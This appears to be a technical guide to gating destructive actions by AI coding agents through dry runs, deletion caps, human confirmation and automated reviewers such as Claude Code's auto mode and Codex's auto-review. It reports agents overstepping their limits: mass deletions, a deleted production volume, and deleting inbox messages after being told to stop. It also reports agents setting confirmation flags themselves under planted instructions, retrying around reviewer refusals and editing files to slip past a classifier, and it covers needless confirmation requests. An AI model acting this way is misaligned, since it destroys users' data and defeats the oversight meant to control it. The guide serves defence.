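A dry run selects the targets of an action without changing them. `git clean -n`, for example, lists the files that `git clean` would remove. For a database, the gate can count the rows that match a deletion's condition before allowing the deletion. It can also run the deletion inside a transaction, a set of changes that the database applies together or not at all, then read the number of affected rows and cancel the transaction. Keeping the transaction open while a person decides would keep those rows locked, so if approval is slow, the gate should cancel the transaction, request approval, and check the number again when it repeats the deletion.

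The count can be too low when a database automatically deletes dependent records, as many do. Removing 40 customers may also remove thousands of their bookings, but PostgreSQL, a widely used database, reports only the 40. A dry run also has to follow the same path as the real action. In the junction case, a list made by the agent's own script would have shown 55,550 files, although the test copy held only 7,332. A separate count with a tool that skips junctions would have returned 7,332 and made the deletion look safe. Some dry runs, such as the one in EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service, only test whether the caller has permission.

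The gate must run the test itself, because a model can skip a safeguard that it controls. Many MCP tools delete only if the call includes a flag such as `confirm=true`, but the model sets that flag. When Yao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a deletion the user had requested, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it. In another test, the user asked several cheap models to delete one note from a list, and planted text that didn't mention the flag told them to delete a second. The models tried to delete the second note 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting the flag themselves.

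A newer form of MCP call could help here. In an example from a July release candidate for the protocol, a server responds to a call with the question "Delete 3 files?", and the client has to resend the call with the answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The user then sees the number of files, provided that the host passes the question on and the server counted correctly.

### Harm from steps that are each permitted

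A gate that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then sends to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so the last step looks fine on its own. Deletions can combine the same way. An agent might copy a table, delete the original because a copy exists, and later delete the copy as a leftover.

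Their answer is a monitor that records what each call actually did and where each file came from. If the agent makes a new file $z'$ from inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the file inherits the ancestry $\mathcal{L}$ of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k)$$

The monitor's record therefore shows that report.csv comes from raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown" (meaning the record has gaps). The gate blocks actions that return "violation" or "unknown".

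Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open models, each in 120 runs that contained an attack. The gate reduced the number of runs in which the agent caused forbidden effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the gate. The memory of earlier steps was the most important part for catching harm that had built up. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 such violations, compared with 48 without the links between files and 16 without the accumulated record.

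These results depend on tools that report all their effects, which a shell script does not. When the researchers hid part of the record, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80, and the completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 76.7 percent because the gate blocked so many unknowns. (The paper also tries out the monitor's findings as a prompt for human reviewers.)

A cap on the number of deletions is much cruder and needs no record of where anything came from. Malhotra's agent cleaned up unused workloads, which are jobs that run on a shared cluster of computers. One step in its command produced an empty result, which removed the filter, so the command selected every workload. The agent deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. It was using Malhotra's token, so it had permission for every deletion.

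A neighbouring team then capped the number of deletions per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace (a section of the cluster). Malhotra thinks such a cap would have stopped his agent after a few tens of workloads. People can bypass the team's cap in an emergency, but not from inside an agent's session. A proxy labels each request with the agent's identity, because an agent that chose its own name could get a fresh allowance by changing it.

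Such a cap limits deletions as a budget limits spending, and it refills in the same way. At 20 deletions an hour, a faulty agent left unnoticed for a 12-hour night can still delete 240 workloads, more than Malhotra lost. Reaching the cap should therefore alert someone or end the run. The cap also has to count the things deleted rather than the calls, since the script in the junction case was a single command. No cap would have prevented PocketOS's loss of its database, because a single request deleted the one volume that held it.

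### A rule table for a small company

Suppose a small company takes bookings through a production database and tests its software on a staging database, which it rebuilds every night from invented data. An agent is fixing a fault in the program that imports bookings. All its requests pass through a proxy that holds the credentials and applies these rules in order:

1. Refuse to delete a production database, table or backup, to send data to an address outside the company's list, or to change the gate's own rules.
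2. Allow queries through a read-only login to production, and allow changes to staging, with a cap of 20 deleted tables per run.
3. Ask about everything else, and refuse if nobody is there to answer.

| Proposed command | What the gate finds | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT count(*) FROM bookings` | Production, read-only login | Allow | The database rejects any change from this login |
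| `DROP TABLE import_test` | Staging, third table deleted in this run | Allow | The nightly rebuild restores staging, and the run is under its cap |
| `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE status = 'cancelled'` | Production, 312 rows in the dry run | Ask | The request may be legitimate, but undoing it means restoring a backup |
| `DROP TABLE bookings` | Production, though the agent described it as staging | Refuse | No routine task needs this, and the loss would stop the business |
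| `python tidy.py` | A script from this run, no rule matches | Ask | The text does not show what the script will delete |
| `curl -T bookings.csv` to a file-sharing site | An address outside the company's list | Refuse | Nobody can recall the data once it has left |

The fourth command repeats the PocketOS mistake, and the gate catches it by looking up which database the request would reach. If the agent joined the second and fourth commands into one line, the gate would refuse the whole line. The first command is safe partly because it returns only a number. A query for customers' names would also leave the database unchanged, but the harness would send the names to the model's vendor. The company may therefore want to limit the read-only login to tables without personal details.

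Scripts are likely to cause most of the approval requests, because a coding agent writes them all day. The company can avoid many of these requests by running scripts in a sandbox that holds a copy of the code and has no route to production. Any script can run there without approval, so the gate is needed only for scripts that have to run outside the sandbox.

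## Asking a person to confirm

Under the booking company's rules, a person has to approve the deletion of 312 cancelled bookings from production. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask a person to approve actions while the agent is working. How much protection approval gives depends on what the request shows and how carefully the person reads it.

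### One confirmation, step by step

1. Hold: the harness receives the agent's tool call, stores it with all its details and does not run it.
2. Show: the gate looks up the target, does the dry run and sends a request to someone with authority over the database.
3. Decide: the person approves the action, edits it or refuses it.
4. Finish: after an approval, the harness runs the stored call exactly as the person saw it. After a refusal, the agent gets an error message with the reason.

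An edit creates a new action. If the person limits the deletion to bookings cancelled before 2024, the gate has to check its rules and count the rows again, since a mistyped date could match more bookings than the person intended.

The agent needs the reason for a refusal because it may otherwise look for another way to do the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several requests when the agent switched to a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Giving a reason doesn't always help. OpenAI built a test that starts just after an automated reviewer has refused an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, while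 GPT-6 Astra never did. The gate should therefore record what the person refused and block later commands that would have the same effect.

### What the request should contain

Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for a confirmation request. It should quote the user's original limits, show the exact action from the monitor's record, state the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and link each claim to evidence the person can check. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. For the 312 bookings, the request might look like this:

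| Part | What the person sees | Where the gate gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | "Fix the import fault. Leave existing bookings alone." | The original task |
| The exact action | `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE status = 'cancelled'`, on production | The stored call and the operator's records |
| The effect | 312 bookings disappear | The dry run |
| The way back | Restore last night's backup and re-enter today's bookings | The operator's records |
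| What is unknown | The count leaves out dependent records, such as refunds | The limits of the dry run |

None of these parts comes from the agent's description. The first two together show that the deletion goes against the task, which a person would not learn from a prompt with only the command. The last row matters because a confident but incomplete summary could lead even a careful person to approve. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust such a summary too much, so they want missing evidence to be shown as missing.

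### Timeouts, batches, plans and typed names

A request needs a time limit, since the person may be asleep or in a meeting. When the limit passes, the gate should block the deletion, as it does when an agent runs unattended, and notify the agent that nobody answered. The agent can then do other work and mention the blocked deletion in its final report. Customers may also cancel more bookings before the person approves, so the gate should request confirmation again if the repeated count differs from the first.

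Batching puts several actions into one request. If an agent is set to delete forty old export files, one request takes less time to answer than forty and shows the total. But people skim long lists and could easily miss a current customer file among the forty. The gate can reduce this risk by batching only actions of the same kind and requiring separate confirmation for any unusual target.

Some agents write a plan first and ask the person to approve all of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but approve 97 percent of requests for single actions. People evidently read the plans, though many of the rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than danger.

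A plan also cannot cover what the agent will do when something goes wrong. Crane's agent deleted a volume only after it ran into a credential mismatch. In the junction case, "rebuild the test copy" would have looked harmless in any plan. Approval should therefore cover only the actions and targets named in the plan, and the gate should still hold everything else for confirmation.

For the few deletions that could stop the business, the gate can ask the person to type the target's name, as GitHub does before it deletes a code repository. If the gate asks for the name before showing the rest of the request, someone who believes the agent is deleting a staging volume will type that volume's name, and the gate will detect the mismatch. The person must type it somewhere the agent can't reach, because an agent that controls the browser could fill in the box itself. None of the user studies below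 tested typed names, so the benefit of typing them is unmeasured.

### Questions from the model and questions from the gate

In all the cases above, the gate triggers the request for confirmation, but a model can also stop and request it without a gate. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, a text that specifies which actions need the user's approval. OpenAI writes the rules for high-risk actions, and developers can add a policy for their own product.

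OpenAI tests how well its models follow such policies when they operate a computer. The table gives the scores, out of 1, for GPT-5.5, from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and for the three GPT-5.6 models, from OpenAI's next system card.

| Model | Payments | Important messages | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
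| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The models do best on payments and important messages, where the need to ask is fairly obvious. The general score was already 0.94 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and has not improved since. If this score is the share of cases the model handles correctly, an agent that meets 100 such cases a week will get about seven wrong.

A confirmation policy can still prevent much harm. OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, with and without the policy. The policy cut Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent and its rate of destructive actions from 2.9 percent to zero. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, and it took no destructive actions either way.

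OpenAI can also change the policy without retraining the model. When testers found weaknesses in how its always-on agents, called dots, asked before disclosing sensitive information, OpenAI revised the policy. The revision mitigated the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask for permission.

But the policy is still text that the model may ignore or misapply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A model may also fail to ask for confirmation because it has mistaken production for staging.

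Models can also ask for confirmation too often. OpenAI tests for unnecessary requests, which it had classed as a deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Questions from the model are most useful when the user's intent is unclear, as with the user who wrote "cancel my job". The gate checks the finished command, from which it is hard to tell which job the user meant.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues note that a task such as reorganising a login system can trigger dozens of prompts, each of which interrupts the developer's work.

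Many users respond by switching off the prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do.

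*Let the Agent Do It?* attributes some repeated approvals to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a user who keeps clicking "approve" doesn't necessarily trust the agent. A harness that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat a tired user's clicks as a preference and stop requesting confirmation.

### The 1,053-tester study

A perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless, so Claude Code's 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. Measuring carelessness requires planting a dangerous request and counting how many people refuse it.

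Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer, which bases its decisions on the proposed action and the user's instructions.

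The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89 percent). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers refused only six that the reviewer had let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Testers refused the planted command about 17 percent of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5 percent of the time when they saw it after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

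Anthropic, the vendor, ran this study and published it while making the reviewer the default. The testers had nothing to lose because they were not working on their own code, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment. Anthropic gives no matching figures for harmless commands, which a strict reviewer might also block. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

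### Why other studies find more careful people

People did much better in Yan's study, which had no connection to a vendor. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused about 60 percent of the unrequested ones, but 12 of them still let the agent delete the timesheet.

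Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so the artificial setting alone cannot explain Anthropic's low figure. The prompts probably made a difference. Yan's participants saw only 18, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to a developer's working day.

Another of Yan's groups, of 35 people, first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but were less careful, approving 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

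That comparison is exploratory and leaves out people who had chosen "never", because they saw no prompt. But even with their automatic blocks included, 60 percent of the unrequested actions ran in the group that set rules, compared with 40 percent in the group that approved each action. People who had set rules may have already felt protected. Reducing the number of prompts may therefore not be enough to make people read the remaining ones.

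### Four interfaces compared

Better prompts might help more. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, whom they recruited through social media and divided equally among four interfaces:

- Short description: a conventional prompt that briefly describes the action.
- Exact details: the same prompt with the exact tool, file and recipient.
- Full log: those details, the user's original limits and a list of everything the agent has done, in time order.
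- Ledger: the same facts as the log, arranged according to the four principles above, with one sentence on the combined effect.

The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, six harmless and six that broke the user's limits, for 960 decisions in all. Hossain and colleagues also measured how well people understood the situation and how long they took, and used a standard questionnaire to measure how demanding they found the work, with higher scores meaning more effort.

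| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. People approved more than half of the unsafe actions when they saw only a short description, and about a third when they saw the full log. They approved even fewer with the ledger, but its advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment for task, workflow length and order, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

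The ledger had no advantage over the log when the breach depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The better interfaces took about twice as long to use as the short description and felt more demanding. People using them also refused slightly more harmless actions. The volunteers took part only in a short session in which half of the requests were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who sees one dangerous request in thousands would probably do worse with any of the four interfaces.

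### What a prompt is worth

A simple calculation can show which actions deserve a prompt. Let $p$ be the chance that the action would cause harm, $L$ the loss if it did, $d$ the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and $c$ the cost of asking. The prompt pays for itself if

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

Suppose a harmful deletion would cost the booking company $200,000. The table shows the expected loss that one check prevents, using the two catch rates from Anthropic's study. The $200,000 figure and the chances of harm are illustrative.

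| Chance of harm, $p$ | Expected loss, $p \times L$ | Person, $d = 0.136$ | Automated reviewer, $d = 0.89$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $20.00 | $2.72 | $17.80 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $0.03 | $0.18 |

Hossain's volunteers needed 16.3 seconds for a conventional prompt, which costs about 45 cents at an assumed $100 an hour. Asking a person is therefore worthwhile for the riskier action, where it prevents $2.72 of expected loss, but not for the safer one, where it prevents 3 cents. Asking breaks even when the chance of harm is about 1 in 60,000.

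The true cost is higher because the interruption breaks the person's concentration and some refusals are mistakes. If people refuse 8 percent of harmless actions, as they did with the conventional prompt, and each mistaken refusal creates $5 of extra work, these mistakes add about 40 cents per prompt.

The same method can justify a longer request. The ledger took 17 seconds longer than the short description, at an added cost of 47 cents, and raised the share of unsafe actions caught from 45 to about 76 percent. That gain is worth about $6 for an action with an expected loss of $20, but only 6 cents for one with an expected loss of 20 cents. The gain may be smaller where unsafe requests are rare, but the longer request clearly makes more sense for the riskier actions.

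Needless prompts also make the important ones less effective. Suppose 50 prompts for one-in-a-million actions come before one for a one-in-10,000 action. If the person's catch rate falls from 17 to 5 percent, as in Anthropic's study, the value of the important prompt falls from $3.40 to $1.00. Even at the 17 percent catch rate, the 50 earlier prompts together prevent only $1.70 of expected loss, but they take up about $23 of the person's time.

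Removing those 50 prompts would save money even if the person's attention never recovered, and Yan's results suggest it might not. But the saving depends on estimating $p$ correctly. If a command's real chance of harm turns out to be 1 in 10,000, the company has removed a prompt worth $2.72 to save 45 cents.

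## Automated review in place of a person

An automated reviewer answers approval requests so that a person doesn't have to be there to answer them. This matters most in unattended runs, where a harness without a reviewer can only refuse every request or approve them all. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three finished code changes by morning. His agent ran under auto mode, Anthropic's built-in reviewer for Claude Code.

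### The path of one action

Anthropic describes three tiers, which auto mode applies in order:

1. Fixed rules: tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. Users can add their own rules for particular commands.
2. Project edits: the agent can write and edit files inside the project folder without review, because version control can usually restore them.
3. The classifier: a second model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

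A user's allow rule can let a command skip the classifier. Auto mode therefore suspends the broadest rules, such as those that allow any Python command. Narrow rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that they can let through a command with a destructive argument. An optional setting prevents most of these cases by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier, but this adds a short wait to each command.

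The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs immediately. Otherwise, the classifier receives the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

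The classifier is instructed to judge what an action does, whatever the command looks like. It treats commands joined with `&&` as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It also blocks a forced deletion of a folder if the command gives the target only as a variable whose value it cannot find in the conversation. The agent can then retry with the exact path.

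### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's prose, which might contain a persuasive but false claim, such as that a branch belongs to the agent. It does not receive the results of tool calls either, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

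When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on real overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check a fact that appears only in a tool result. If an agent cancels job abc123, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In the junction case, a classifier like this could have read the deletion script but not a folder listing that showed the 614 junctions.

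According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier now also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests reviewers in a harness that can roll back a command if the reviewer blocks it. A reviewer in such a harness can take a command's actual effects into account. This works for files and databases under the harness's control, but not for emails, which no harness can roll back.

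### How it reads consent

The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. Anthropic sets out four levels of rules:

- Hard blocks apply whatever the user has asked for. The only built-in one covers sending data to outsiders.
- Soft blocks cover other risky actions, including destructive ones.
- Exceptions lift a soft block for routine actions.
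- An explicit request from the user lifts any remaining soft block.

The soft blocks include production migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, and deleting a lasting resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name. As written, these rules cover both the Replit migration and the PocketOS deletion, neither of which involved auto mode. The last rule makes no distinction between staging and production, so it would have applied even though Crane's agent believed the volume was a staging one.

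A general request doesn't lift a block. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the remote server, but "force-push this branch" does. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise any action. An approval normally covers one action, so a later force-push needs a new one.

Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. However, the classifier looks for the ban in the conversation each time, and the ban can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule when users need a guarantee.

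Companies need fixed rules for the same reason. A developer's personal exception can override the company's soft block, but not a deny rule in the company's central settings.

### Refusals and sub-agents

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, often just the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The agent therefore usually needs only one retry after a mistaken refusal. At Gusto, a business-software company, about 10 percent of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a refusal, according to Vorwerck.

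After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to approve actions again. In the March design, an unattended run ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action. This lets the rest of the work go ahead, but it also gives an agent that keeps trying more chances to find something the classifier will allow.

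Auto mode fails closed, meaning it refuses an action if the reviewer returns no usable answer. This can happen when Anthropic's server times out.

An agent can also pass part of its work to a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own instructions. In that session, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so anything in it looks as if the user authorised it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, while the user's message is still available.

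The classifier then reviews the sub-agent's actions as usual. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier checks its work and adds a warning to its report if something looks wrong. The warning comes too late to prevent a deletion, but it may stop the main agent from acting on a report that planted instructions have corrupted.

### Where auto mode is now the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since become the default on every plan for sessions a person starts in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

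Some sessions still start in Manual mode, in which a person approves most actions. These include scripted runs and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that if a code repository's settings file specifies auto mode, Claude Code uses the built-in default instead of the mode in the user's own settings. That default is now usually auto mode, so opening a stranger's project can override a user's choice of Manual mode.

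The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. When Claude Code sends its own review requests, it now sends them to Claude Sonnet 5 by default. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers instead review actions as part of the agent's ordinary model requests.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

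| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions the first would block, so it can allow some of them but can't block anything the first let through. This reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

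The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to accidental deletions, but it comes from about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user wrote "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

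These mistakes are hard to avoid because people rarely spell out everything they would allow. A classifier that required exact permission would block much of what users want. The current rule that an approval normally covers one action addresses part of the problem, but Anthropic has not published a new figure for the same test.

### Ten dangerous calls in ten thousand

Dangerous actions are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more mistaken blocks than correct ones. The table applies Anthropic's error rates to a hypothetical agent that makes 10,000 tool calls, 10 of which are dangerous.

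| Result | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous calls stopped | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous calls let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Together, the two stages block about 40 harmless calls and 8 dangerous ones, and let 2 dangerous calls through. The second stage avoids some 800 needless interruptions but lets through one more dangerous call. That is worthwhile if the extra call deletes a branch that a colleague still has on a laptop, but not if it deletes the only copy of a database.

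Only about one block in six is correct, so a user who overrides a block will usually be right. Users may then get into the habit of overriding blocks without looking, as people do when they approve prompts.

The risk also adds up over time. If each dangerous call has a 17 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

$$1 - 0.83^{10} \approx 0.84$$

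A company that runs agents all year should therefore expect some dangerous actions to pass the reviewer, and still needs backups and delayed deletion.

### A test built from ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 routine system administration requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each simulated system also contained similar items that the agent had to leave alone, such as other people's jobs. The requests varied in how clearly they named the action, how many items they covered and whether they concerned a test or production system.

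Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests under auto mode and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Each request had a fixed rule defining which items the agent could touch, and another model judged every action against that rule. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unsafe actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
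| Delete stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete code branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| Total | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The 81 percent includes actions that never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the project file where the simulated system kept its records. Auto mode allows such edits without review, which accounts for 51 of the 115 misses.

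How much this gap matters depends on the project. Editing a local list of files does not delete anything from a real cloud store, so the simulation probably overstates the danger for ordinary software. But some projects contain files that control live servers, and an unreviewed edit to one of those could do real damage once another program applies it.

Even with the edits excluded, the classifier let through 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed, or 70.3 percent, so the way of counting explains only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Anthropic collected overeager actions from its employees' ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. Ji and colleagues warn that the two rates are not directly comparable.

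Their tasks are hard for this classifier because it does not receive tool results. It can flag the deletion of a whole group of jobs as risky, but it often lacks the information to identify whose job a single name refers to. In the test, the classifier missed a larger share of unsafe actions when the request named one item than when the request covered many, although differences between the tasks explain part of this gap.

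Auto mode also made little difference to the final results. The agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with it and 29.7 percent with no permission checks. The gain came entirely from service restarts, where safe completions rose from 43.8 to 59.4 percent. The results for jobs and code branches did not change, and safe completions of file deletions fell from 21.9 to 18.8 percent.

The test used one agent model and simulated systems. It covered auto mode as of April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules. Still, the results suggest that an operator should not rely on this kind of reviewer to tell apart similar items with different owners.

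### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. The threshold for serious harm was about as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

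Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those in which a person approved actions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

This comparison has the advantage of using real work, but the way the sessions were selected could explain some or all of the difference. Auto mode was optional at the time, and careful users may have kept manual approval for production systems, as Anthropic advised. That would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group.

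The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and 20 of each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions, so readers cannot rule this out.

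### Codex's automatic review

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, but whether an action is reviewed depends on where it takes place. The agent works in a sandbox and must ask permission to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent answers those requests in place of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same.

OpenAI reports that, in its own use, the reviewer approved about 99 percent of requests, and sessions stopped for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. After a refusal, Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. OpenAI also stops a run automatically after repeated refusals, in case the agent is trying to game the reviewer. The company's safety tests used partly artificial data, because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

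Codex does not review actions that the sandbox permits, so `git clean -xfd` could erase a project's untracked files. Claude Code's classifier blocks a similar command by default, but Claude Code lets project edits through. Operators of either product need a backup of untracked project files.

Attackers can sometimes get past both kinds of reviewer. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after improvements. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure predicts how often the classifier misses an honest mistake.

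Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products. The company ran each of 72 scenarios containing planted instructions ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

Most of that difference seems to come from the agents' models. With no reviewer or permission prompts, the average attack success rate was 0.09 percent against the Claude models and 19.03 percent against Sol. Codex's reviewer thus prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Sol, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. The test left out the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

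Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). The test also covered only planted instructions, so it does not show which reviewer is better at stopping an agent that has misunderstood its user.

### When a person should still review

An automated reviewer is probably an improvement for someone who clicks through prompts or has switched them off, as Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers suggests.

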